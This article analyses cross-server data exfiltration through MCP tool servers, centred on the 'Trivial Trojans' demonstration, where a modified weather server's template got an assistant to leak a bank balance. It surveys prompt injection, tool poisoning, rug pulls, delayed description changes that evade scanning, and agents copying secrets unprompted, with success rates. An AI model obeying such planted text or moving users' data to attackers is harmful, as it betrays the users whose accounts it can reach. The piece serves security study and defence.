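# Trivial Trojans: how a minimal malicious MCP server can leak data from an agent's other tools

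## How can one tool server reach another server's data?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. MCP lets an AI assistant search a company's files, query a database or send a message through programs, called servers, that other people have written. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and Claude's directory listed over 950 servers.

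Many users connect several servers at once, and these may come from unrelated developers. In July 2025 Nicola Croce and Tobin South published *Trivial Trojans*, a paper in which a slightly altered weather server got an AI assistant to read a bank balance through a separate, legitimate server and send it to an outsider. The protocol's designers meant to keep servers apart, and they did keep the connections separate, but the same model receives the text from every connection.

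### Hosts, servers and one ordinary tool call

The application that a person runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the host. It connects a language model to one or more servers. Despite the name, a server is often a small program on the user's own computer. For each server the host creates a client, a component that looks after that one connection. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, another code editor: when it connects to an error-tracking service and then to the user's files, it creates two clients. (Croce and South use "client" for the whole host.)

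A server provides much of what it offers as tools, which are functions that the model can ask the host to run, such as fetching a forecast or sending an email. A server can also offer prompt templates, which are ready-made instructions that the user picks from a menu, and resources, such as file contents, that the application attaches as background. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the user controls prompt templates, the application controls resources and the model controls tools.

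A question about the weather in San Francisco takes this path:

1. The host asks each connected server for a list of its tools. Every entry has a name, a description in plain language and a specification of the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The host combines the lists from all servers into a single registry for the model. (A host with many servers can load the entries as they become relevant.)
3. The user asks the question. The model matches it against the descriptions, picks the weather tool and fills in the arguments, here the city and the units.
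4. The host intercepts the call, asks the user for approval if its settings require that, and passes the call to the weather server.
5. The server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The host adds the line to the conversation, and the model writes its answer from it.

A model's context is all the text it works from at a given moment. By step 5, the context holds the user's question, the tool descriptions and the weather server's reply. Whoever wrote the weather server wrote both its tool description and its reply.

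### Separate connections, one context

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*, part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, includes the isolation principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The same principle appeared in the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) and in the June 2025 revision, which was current when Croce and South published.

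Because of this isolation, a weather server can communicate only with its own client within the host. It cannot directly send a request to the bank server or fetch the conversation transcript. The host keeps the full history and is supposed to give each server only the information it needs.

But the same specification also makes the host responsible for "context aggregation across clients", which brings the servers' text together. The maintainers limit MCP to the exchange of context and leave each application to decide how to use its model and manage what the servers supply. A host can therefore follow every rule on connections and still show the model text from all the servers at once.

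The model can also copy text from one tool's result into a call to another tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a shopping server that creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into its next call to add an item. The maintainers point out that the protocol has no special concept for such a value, which is an ordinary string in one result and an ordinary argument in a later call. Both calls in their example go to the same server, but nothing ties an ordinary string to the server it came from, so a model can also copy an account balance into any tool that accepts text.

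Useful work depends on the model passing data between servers. Suppose a user has a calendar server from one company and an email server from another, and asks the assistant to offer a colleague two free hours on Thursday. The model calls the calendar tool to read the day's appointments, finds the gaps, writes them into a message and calls the email tool. Information from the calendar has now reached the email server, although the two servers never contacted each other. If the host had blocked that transfer, the assistant could not have completed the task.

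Data can pass from one server to another, and one server can also influence how the model uses another's tools. In a travel-planning example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, a prompt template from a travel server can lead the model to call a tool on a separate weather server. The maintainers present this kind of combination as the "real power" of MCP. The travel server in the example is benign, but the same mechanism would work for a malicious one.

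### Instructions from the wrong author

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models follow instructions in whatever content reaches them and cannot reliably rank those instructions by source. The user's request, a web page and a tool description all become one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

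Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name. Programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models allow no such guarantee, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for data. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it, the model receives that line in the same input as the recruiter's instructions. Developers can lower the odds that the model follows such instructions, but David C thinks they may never remove the risk entirely.

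The same article proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it. The phrase goes back to 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the company's compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the company's billing file, which ordinary users did not. In the attack, as described in UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the user names the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write there and, because it may, the compiler overwrites the bills.

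An AI assistant connected to a bank server is in much the same position as that compiler. The user has given the host access to the account, but the weather server has none. If text from the weather server leads the model to request the balance, the bank server receives a properly authorised call from the user's own host and answers it, so a stronger password on the account would not help. Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler, for instance by making it rely on the user's own permissions for any file the user names. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the confusion arises from how they process text, and no comparable fix exists for that.

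An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some means of sending data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A single server can supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish text by opening pull requests.

The combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is easier to miss when it is spread across several servers, because each may look reasonable on its own. A malicious server supplies two of these parts, since its descriptions and replies are untrusted content and its author can collect any argument that the model passes to it. The user adds the private data by connecting another server that holds it. Willison particularly criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. When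 researchers found such leaks in finished products, the vendors usually blocked the route by which the data got out, but no vendor is responsible for a combination of servers that a user has chosen. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, says that the weakness arises whenever a model has tools and may also read untrusted text, so the protocol did not create it.

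### What researchers had shown before July 2025

Most of the mechanism was public by the end of April 2025. On 1 April, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for prompt injection in a tool's description. The model reads the whole description, while the user typically sees a shortened version or only the tool's name. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, tried two such attacks on Cursor.

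One attack used a tool that claimed to add numbers. Its description led the agent to read two files from the user's computer, the user's private login key and a configuration file that can hold credentials for other servers, and to pass both to the malicious server. Cursor asked for approval, but the dialog did not display the full input, so the user could not see that the key was being sent. The other attack involved a second, trusted server with a tool for sending email. The malicious server's planted text changed how the agent used the email tool, so that every email went to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. This worked without the agent needing to call the malicious tool. Invariant Labs showed both results in screenshots but did not report how often they occurred.

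A follow-up demonstration, which Willison described on 9 April, was closer to the later bank case. Invariant Labs connected an agent to a server for the user's WhatsApp account and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool looked innocent at first but changed its description after installation. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. It used the WhatsApp server both to read the history and to send it, so the malicious server supplied only the instructions.

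*Jumping the line*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits on 21 April, showed that text planted in a tool description can influence the model before anyone has used a tool, because a host may load descriptions into the context as soon as it connects to a server. In the firm's test, a poisoned description caused assistants, including Claude Desktop, to add a harmful element to the system commands they produced. It would have opened the user's home folder to other accounts on the machine. An approval prompt can still stop the resulting command, but it comes too late to stop the change in the model's behaviour, and a user who does not understand the command is likely to approve it. Trail of Bits also described the flaw in the isolation principle, which is that servers need no channel between them if one of them can get the model to act as a relay.

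Two days later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* applied this to data theft. The planted description had no effect until a common phrase came up in the conversation. The model then sent the malicious server the whole conversation so far, including other tools' output. The firm suggested that an attacker could instead wait for text resembling a bank account number, but did not report testing this.

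These were all single demonstrations. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025), a preprint from the same month, measured how widely a related attack worked on tools for LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. The malicious tools were disguised as helpers. One was presented as a way to check the format of a location before an airport search, but the description of its input field also included a request for the user's current address. Because agents routinely pass the results of one tool to the next, such a helper can collect other tools' output without issuing any strange-looking command.

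The researchers wrote a program, Chord, that generated a malicious helper for each target tool and tested it five times before the target in the agent's sequence of calls and five times after. Of the 281 tools they gathered, they could configure and run 66. The agent used the malicious helper alongside the target for 50 of those 66. The helper obtained the target's data in 48 cases and corrupted the target's input or results in 45.

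Those totals overstate how reliable the attack was, because a tool counted if at least one of five attempts succeeded. In a separate test on ten of the susceptible tools, harvesting worked in 49 percent of attempts when the helper ran before the target and in 46 percent when it ran after. None of four existing defences lowered the rate when the helper ran first. With a defence in place, it was between 50 and 59 percent, and Li and colleagues attribute such increases to randomness in the model's behaviour. The version Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 keeps the same headline figures and defines the attacker's assumed position more precisely.

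None of the 66 targets was an MCP server. The researchers argued that the attack would also work on MCP, because MCP hosts also use descriptions to choose tools and anyone can publish a server. But the person exposed would often be different, because a developer selects the tools for a LangChain agent, while someone who only wants a weather forecast may install an MCP server directly on their own computer, as in the scenario Croce and South staged.

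## What did the Trivial Trojans demonstration do, and what did it prove?

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) wanted to show how little an attacker needs to steal data across servers. One of them played the victim, using a real bank account. They did not steal a password, exploit a flaw in the bank's software or run any infrastructure of their own.

### The set-up

The weather server came from the official Model Context Protocol tutorial. The tutorial teaches beginners to build a small server with two tools, one for forecasts and one for weather alerts, and connect it to Claude Desktop. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines to the tutorial's code. The forecasts still worked, so a person who tried the server or skimmed its code would have seen an ordinary weather service.

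The added lines created a tool and a prompt template. The tool sent whatever the model gave it to an outside web address, which belonged to a free service that displays incoming data to anyone with the link. The template offered personalised weather advice. It presented checking the user's bank balance as a way to fit the advice to their budget, and sending the data as routine service improvement.

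The other server was also a simple example, but a legitimate one. It gave access to an account at Monzo, an app-based British bank. The author had installed it separately and authorised it through OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give an application access to an account without sharing the password. According to Monzo's developer documentation, the application's access token has no permissions until the customer approves access in the Monzo app. A balance request returns the available balance, the total including savings pots, the currency and the amount spent that day.

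Croce and South loaded both servers into Claude Desktop 0.12.9 without extra security controls, a setup they describe as default usage. They do not name the Claude model the application was running.

### The run

The user chose the weather server's template. The model called the forecast tool and then, following the template, found and called the bank server's balance tool. It passed the balance, the user's location and the time to the weather server's sending tool. The attacker's web page displayed the balance, £1,469.36, while the user's conversation showed the weather.

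Croce and South write that the agent executed this sequence "automatically", meaning that the model worked through the steps without further guidance. Claude Desktop still asked for approval before every tool call, including the one that sent the data out, and the author accepted each time. The paper assumes that an ordinary user would do the same because the requests looked consistent with personalised weather advice.

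Preparation took less than two hours and cost nothing. Croce and South conclude that an attacker needs only undergraduate-level Python. The change is small enough to make that plausible, but they did not test the claim with a novice. The two hours also don't include getting a stranger to install the server.

### A chosen template and a hidden description

The weather server's planted instructions were in a template rather than a tool's description, so the demonstration is prompt injection but not, strictly, tool poisoning as Invariant Labs defined it.

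A template is less useful to an attacker because it does nothing until the user picks it. A poisoned tool description can influence the model as soon as the host loads it, as Trail of Bits had shown in April. In 2026, Microsoft described a version of this attack set in a finance department. A company connects its agent to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details, and the server's developer later changes the tool description without anyone reviewing it. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its call to the outside server. The analyst has not picked anything from that server and sees a normal answer.

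However, the user's choice of a template offers less protection than it seems to. Templates are "user-controlled", but according to the Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026), this refers to who decides when to use a template, "not who authors its content". The server's developer writes the text. Each message in a template has a role, either user or assistant, and in the maintainers' example the text has the user role. A model can therefore receive an attacker's instructions where it normally finds the user's. A model that has learned to distrust text from tools might be less careful with text in the user role, but Croce and South did not test the same instructions through both tools and templates.

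### The conditions the attack needs

Croce and South acknowledge that the attack works only if the victim already has a server that holds something valuable, the bank login is still valid, and the victim accepts the approval prompts without much thought. A careful user might wonder why a weather service needs to send anything to an outside address.

"Trivial Trojans" cites a 30-hour expiry for Monzo's refresh tokens and infers that attackers have a limited window. Monzo's documentation describes access tokens that last several hours, which some applications can renew without asking the customer to log in again. The victim triggers the theft by running the template, so the login has to be valid only then. The expiry should therefore protect people who rarely use their bank server more than people who use it every day.

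The number of Monzo customers at risk was also smaller than the paper suggests. A reply in *Monzo OAuth “Whoops!” Error*, a thread on the bank's community forum, explains that the developer interface connects only to the developer's own account or to those of a few users the developer explicitly allows. The thread adds that public applications must go through Open Banking, which is harder to join. A likely victim in 2025 was therefore someone with the technical skill to set up the access, who was perhaps also more suspicious than average.

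By 2026 connecting a bank account to an assistant had become much easier. Anthropic's *Grasshopper Bank* page, in Claude's directory, lists an MCP server through which Claude can read the accounts and transactions of the bank's customers. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun letting ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read these accounts but cannot move money, and the weather attack needed only read access. Neither launch is evidence that the attack works on these products, but many more people can now put financial data within an assistant's reach, which the attack requires.

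The free service that received the data also limited the attack, because its links expire after seven days without activity. An attacker would have to monitor them or create new ones. The links are public, so anyone who finds or guesses one can read the stolen data.

Croce and South think these limits together confine the practical impact to targeted attacks on people with valuable servers and "limited security awareness". In their conclusion, they make a much stronger claim, calling the threat significant and urgent.

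### What one run can support

A single success is enough to show that the attack is possible. Once the user had approved the calls, nothing in the host, the model or the bank's authorisation stopped a balance from passing from one server to another. This shows that connecting servers separately does not guarantee that their data stays separate.

The run does not show how often the attack works, because a template that succeeds only one time in ten could produce the same screenshot as one that succeeds nine times in ten. Croce and South did not compare models, so the result may depend on the one they used. They also did not try a template that asked for the balance without a pretext, which would have indicated whether the pretext was necessary. The person clicking "allow" knew what the server did and wanted the demonstration to work, so his clicks do not show how unsuspecting users would respond.

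The missing evidence about users matters because the theft needed two sensitive approvals, one to read the balance and one to send it out. Refusing either would have kept the balance from the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a user has a 90 percent chance of approving each request and that the two decisions are independent. The chance of both approvals is then 81 percent. If the chance of approving each request is 50 percent, the chance of both is 25 percent, and the demonstration is compatible with either result.

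In practice, the two decisions would probably not be independent. Someone who believes the pretext when the host asks about the balance will most likely still believe it a few seconds later. If everyone who allows the reading also allows the sending, the chance of both approvals rises to 90 percent in one case and 50 percent in the other. All these figures also depend on the user having run the template and the model following it. If the model followed it in only 80 percent of runs, the 81 percent would fall to about 65 percent.

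### Optional safeguards

Croce and South name three general weaknesses behind the attack: the protocol's safeguards are optional, users can combine tools without restriction, and servers spread without vetting.

Trivial Trojans correctly states that approval prompts are optional. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), stated that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny tool calls, and the Model Context Protocol rules on tools from July 2026 use the same word. In such documents, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, which would be marked "MUST". The recommendations also include showing the user a tool's inputs before the call to avoid data exfiltration.

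The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview has a firmer-looking rule that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the "must" is in lower case, and such words are binding in the specification only when written in capitals. The maintainers add that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is plausible, because a server that receives a call cannot check whether a person approved it. A capitalised "MUST" would give users and reviewers a clearer standard for judging a host, but a careless or malicious host could still ignore it.

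This weakness played no part in the demonstration, though. Claude Desktop followed the recommendation and asked for approval every time, and the balance still leaked. The staged run therefore illustrates how approval can fail when a user accepts a plausible story. Croce and South rely on the wording of the documentation to argue that hosts that never ask for approval are dangerous.

### Unrestricted combination

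Installing a server gives its author a chance to influence a model that can reach the other servers' data. In the demonstration, the weather server never gained access to the bank server. Its author put text in front of a model that had such access, and the model then had to follow the text, find the right tool and copy the result into another call. The user had to choose the template and approve the calls. Croce and South's strongest statement about combining tools, that a newly installed server gains "access to all other servers' data" through the assistant, leaves out most of these steps if taken literally.

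That chance depends on the model and the host. *Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* reports a later experiment with a compromised server, in which agents autonomously called the malicious tool in 90.7 percent of 360 interactions (the abstract also reports the capture of every banking operation that passed between servers). The sentence from *Trivial Trojans* is nearly true for a model that compliant on a host that does not ask for approval, but it is much too strong if the host asks and the user reads the requests.

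The sentence also omits a simpler danger. In the demonstration, the weather server ran as a program on the user's own computer. A malicious program there may be able to read private files, possibly including another server's stored credentials, without any help from a model. The Model Context Protocol overview warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", meaning they can run whatever code their author wrote. Attacking through the model matters more when the malicious server is remote, or when the operating system restricts what a local one can read. Croce and South do not distinguish between these cases.

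They also claim that "each new server exponentially expands the attack surface", meaning the set of openings available to an attacker. Whether the growth is exponential depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | With 5 servers | With 10 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that one known malicious server could target | 4 | 9 |
| Ordered pairs (one server attacks, another holds the data) | 20 | 90 |
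| Combinations of two or more servers | 26 | 1,013 |

If exactly one server is malicious, each new server adds one target. If any server might be malicious, the risks to count are ordered pairs of servers, because a weather server stealing from a bank server is a different risk from the reverse. With *n* servers there are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, so doubling the number of servers roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Only the number of combinations of two or more servers, 2ⁿ − *n* − 1, grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each added server.

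The number of pairs is the better measure for this attack, which needed only a weather server and a bank server. In the table, a set of six servers that includes those two is a separate combination, but it gives the attacker no new way to steal the balance. Some attacks need more parts. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a survey of MCP servers, separates tools that bring in outside text, tools that collect private data and tools that send data out. If three different servers fill those roles, there are 60 possible assignments among 5 servers and 720 among 10, so the growth is still not exponential.

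All of these counts are upper limits, because many servers can't fill any of the roles the attack needs. According to *Parasites in the Toolchain*, 27.2 percent of servers expose at least one tool that an attacker could exploit for one of the three roles. Email and other communication servers were the most common means of sending data out. Adding an email server to a bank server gives stolen data a way out, while adding a calculator creates little new risk if it isn't malicious and handles no outside text. Users can judge the risk of a collection of servers better by what each one can read and send than by how many there are.

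### Unvetted distribution

The third weakness is that developers share servers through GitHub, a site for publishing code, and through community directories, where Croce and South say nobody vets them for security and people choose them by function alone. The attack depends heavily on this because the template is harmless until someone installs the server that contains it. But the demonstration supports this part of the argument least. The author installed his own malicious server, so the run cannot show whether a directory would have listed it, whether a reviewer would have noticed the extra tool, or how many people would have downloaded a weather server from an unknown developer.

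## Does the attack work beyond one staged run?

Croce and South reported a single success, in which one of them approved every call. Other researchers have since run related attacks thousands of times, with success rates from zero to above 90 percent, depending on the model, the host and the exact attack. Criminals have published malicious MCP servers, but the known thefts used simpler methods.

### One compromised server among several

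The closest later test is *Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, the experiment in which agents called a compromised server's tool in 90.7 percent of 360 interactions. The paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes it as a covert logging tool, which captured every banking operation that crossed between servers. If the interactions were independent, a sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points. (The 90.7 percent is probably an average over groups of runs, because 326 calls out of 360 would be 90.6 percent and 327 would be 90.8.)

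The abstract calls this "autonomous invocation", which could mean either that the user never asked for any logging or that the host ran the tool without an approval prompt. If approval prompts were off, the result shows how readily a model carries out the attack, but not whether a user would have stopped it. The abstract also doesn't name the models, and later tests show that the choice of model matters a lot.

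The paper also proposes a "weakest-link property", under which the data an agent can reach is only as confidential as the least secure connected server allows. The number of servers matters too, because an attacker can use any of them. Suppose an agent has ten servers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised. The weakest link caps the chance that the data stays safe at 99 percent, but the chance that none of the ten is compromised is only about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰).

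This reasoning assumes that a compromised server always succeeds, as does Croce and South's claim about access to all other servers' data. Success rates vary between experiments, and *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports a rate of 61.3 percent with no isolation between servers.

### How common the ingredients are

A malicious server needs something to steal and a way to send it out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* measured how often ordinary servers provide these. The researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public listings. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its labels. Of these tools, 5,666 looked risky. The researchers then ran the risky tools in Cursor and could confirm only 1,062, on 370 servers, as exploitable. That may be an undercount, because about 30 percent of the servers needed accounts or tokens that the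 researchers could not easily get.

They confirmed that 128 servers could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. Only two servers could do all three, so an attacker usually needs the user to have connected several servers.

The researchers then built ten chains of popular tools, nine of which spanned different servers. None of the servers was malicious. The researchers planted instructions in outside content, such as a web page, and a simulated user asked Cursor to fetch that content. They had set Cursor to run tools automatically, without approval prompts.

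Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten attempts. Overall, 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. The one that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers think the model did not carry out this attack because the three tools had so little to do with each other.

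If they are right, the pretext in the weather attack probably helped, because it gave the model a reason to connect a forecast with a bank balance. *SOPE* uses the same idea on a larger scale, with 324 real servers altered to request private details suited to their tools, and describes the attack as "highly effective" against seven agents.

The researchers also used the web page, file and email chain to compare seven models in five hosts, trying three styles of planted instruction five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. Even if all 75 independent attempts fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, and a determined attacker would try more than three styles.

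Most of the results support the researchers' conclusion that a model behaves similarly in different hosts, but GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts in the coding agent Codex and in only 3 of 60 elsewhere. A model's leak rate in one host may therefore not predict its rate in another.

### Results on newer models

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in an environment with 16 MCP servers. It changed only the model and kept the rest of the agent fixed, so a product's own safeguards could not affect the comparison. It ran five versions of each of 25 types of attack three times on each model, for a total of 3,375 trials.

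The attack success rate averaged 64.4 percent, ranging from 44.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6 percent for Grok 4.3. The eleven attack types that entered through servers and tools succeeded 62.5 percent of the time.

These averages are not success rates for the weather attack, because they combine very different attacks. One type always succeeded because it redirected network traffic where no model could see it. Some of the names are also misleading. "Data exfiltration", for example, did not involve taking another server's data:

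| Attack type in COPEX | What the attack did | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Got the agent to reveal its list of tools | 85.2% |
| Rug pull | Changed a tool's behaviour after gaining trust | 56.3% |
| Dependency injection | Used tool descriptions to cause unnecessary extra calls | 51.9% |
| Tool poisoning | Used fake validation results to get past security checks | 26.7% |
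| Tool shadowing | Registered tools that shadowed legitimate ones | 0.7% |

Dependency injection is probably the most similar to the weather attack, since both make the model call tools that the user's request does not need. It worked in 40 percent of trials on Claude Opus 4.7 and in 80 percent on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. It never worked on the two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, perhaps because they were not capable enough to follow the planted steps.

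Birhan and colleagues also tried a defence in which a second model scanned for attacks in the user's request, each tool description when a server registered it, and each tool's reply before the main model received it. Across eight attacks and four models, scanning cut the average attack success rate from 80.6 to 41.2 percent. They ran each version only once per model, so the figures are rough.

Scanning stopped every attack that relied on a mismatch between a tool's description and its real behaviour, but it lowered the success rate of dependency injection only from 75 to 70 percent (from 15 to 14 successes in 20 trials). The scanner also did not reread descriptions that changed after registration, so a server could pass the scan with a harmless description and change it later.

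Prompt injection succeeded less often in OpenAI's own tests of two recent models. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, tool replies and similar material worked in 3.77 percent of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In COPEX, instructions hidden in files had worked on GPT-5.5 every time. GPT-5.6 may be much more resistant, but the two sets of attacks were too different to show how much it improved.

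A low success rate can still add up, because a malicious server gets another chance whenever the user starts a conversation. At 3.77 percent per attempt, an attacker with 30 independent attempts would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not fully independent, though, as Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reported that an attack on this model through a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded on 17.8 percent of first attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98 percent by the twentieth. It was only 78.6 percent by the two-hundredth, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Both companies have since released newer models.

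### Secrets that move without an attacker

An agent may also carry secrets between servers without being told to. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and programming tasks, with eight trustworthy MCP servers and no planted instructions. They put fake passwords and access keys in the files, databases and web pages the agent would use. A program then checked whether a later tool call wrote any of these strings somewhere else. The benchmark has 147 tasks and 3,615 recorded runs.

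The researchers separately counted tasks that required the agent to copy everything, including secrets, and focused on tasks it could complete without the secrets, such as writing a report or a script. In these tasks, the agent copied at least one secret in 11.5 percent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 41.3 percent with MiniMax M2.7, with the other three models in between. MiniMax M2.7 also completed the most tasks, so better task performance did not guarantee fewer copied secrets.

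The route mattered even more than the model. When GPT-5.4 moved information from a web browser into local files or databases, it copied secrets in 74.4 percent of runs, including those where the task required copying them. When it came across secrets while doing something else, such as writing a test, it copied none in 39 runs. One likely reason the route matters is that a browser page arrives as a single block of text, while an agent can query a database for only the columns it needs.

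Li, Sun and colleagues also counted moves between tools and between folders, so not all of these copies crossed from one server to another. A copied key that stays in the user's own files has not been stolen. But the results suggest that a malicious helper tool, like those in *Les Dissonances*, might sometimes receive secrets without requesting them.

The effect of detailed instructions depended on the model. A general reminder about privacy had little effect, but explicit rules with examples cut GPT-5.4's unnecessary copying from 13.9 to 0.3 percent. The same rules cut MiniMax M2.7's copying only from 50.9 to 26.9 percent, in a comparison that included the tasks requiring copies.

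### Malicious servers outside the laboratory

In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let an assistant send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its publisher had copied Postmark's code and released it under the same name on npm, a site where developers get software packages. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the sixteenth added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

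Koi observed the added line and about 1,500 downloads a week, but it makes clear that its estimates of the damage are guesses. It assumed that 20 percent of the downloads were in active use, treated those as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. But download counts can include repeat and automated installations. If only 5 percent represented separate active users, the same method would give 750 to 3,750 emails a day.

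The case shows that a trivial malicious server can spread, which Croce and South could not test because they installed their server themselves. An approval prompt would not have revealed the extra recipient, even to a user who checked the email carefully, because the server's code added that recipient after the host had passed on the call.

Postmark-mcp leaked only the emails it already handled, so this was not a cross-server attack like the weather server's. Some of those emails may have contained information the assistant had fetched from other servers, but the package did nothing to make the model fetch it.

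A campaign in August 2026 came closer. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes a server that offered to format and summarise text. After three ordinary tool calls, it changed its tool descriptions and prompt templates to direct the agent towards login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user. Because of the delay, a short security test would find nothing wrong. Pillar confirmed the change by sending the server harmless text and reading its public source code.

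The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to change someone else's project. One account opened 23 in 74 minutes. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and no project had accepted any through GitHub's normal merge process. Fogel reports no victims and no confirmed theft. Deadbugz therefore shows that someone outside research tried to use an agent's other tools against its user, but it doesn't show that the attempt succeeded.

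Other incidents did have victims, but the attackers did not need a model to transfer the data. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that in 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in a legitimate MCP server run by the German web host Mittwald, obtained customers' session tokens (temporary proof that a user has logged in) and compromised 56 customer projects.

In another campaign, fake MCP servers for cryptocurrency traders installed malware as soon as the host started them, before the model called any tool. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Apiiro that the attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February. Some of that money may not have come from people who installed the fake servers.

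Attackers can easily get such servers listed. In October 2026 the security firm OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 public MCP servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of cross-server exfiltration from a real user. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the victim and the bank might not notice the theft. But attackers may have had little reason to try it, since a malicious program on the victim's computer can often steal data directly.

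## Would the proposed defences stop it?

*Trivial Trojans* closes with recommendations. Croce and South advise users to:

- treat every server as potentially malicious, whatever its source or function;
- use only official hosts that enforce approval prompts;
- refuse cross-server access to data unless there is a clear, legitimate need;
- review installed servers regularly and remove unused ones.

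They also propose three changes to the protocol:

- **Declared permissions:** a server would state at installation which interactions with other servers it needs.
- **Access boundaries:** users could mark a server as sensitive, which would restrict its dealings with other servers.
- **Attestation:** developers would sign their servers, and reputation systems would help users judge them.

The victim was already following the second piece of advice, since Claude Desktop asked him before every call. Removing unused servers would not have helped, because he was using the weather server. Someone who treated every server as malicious would not have installed the weather server in a client that could access a bank account. Refusing access without a legitimate need would have stopped the theft, but the template's pretext was designed to make the need look legitimate.

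### Approval prompts

The Model Context Protocol rules of July 2026 still only recommend approval prompts, and people rarely refuse the prompts that hosts do show. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate in Claude Code, its coding agent, at 93 percent. By August the rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

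Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. In a more informative controlled experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

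The result gives some idea of the behaviour that Croce and South had to assume, although the testers may have been less careful because they were not risking their own files, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts. The weather attack takes only three calls, so the early rate is the closer comparison. If 17 percent of users refused the sending call, the other 83 percent would still lose their data. The pretext might make refusals even rarer.

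However, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users might give similar attention to a prompt that appeared only when data was about to move between servers and that named both servers. The specification recommends showing a tool's inputs but does not mention showing where they came from.

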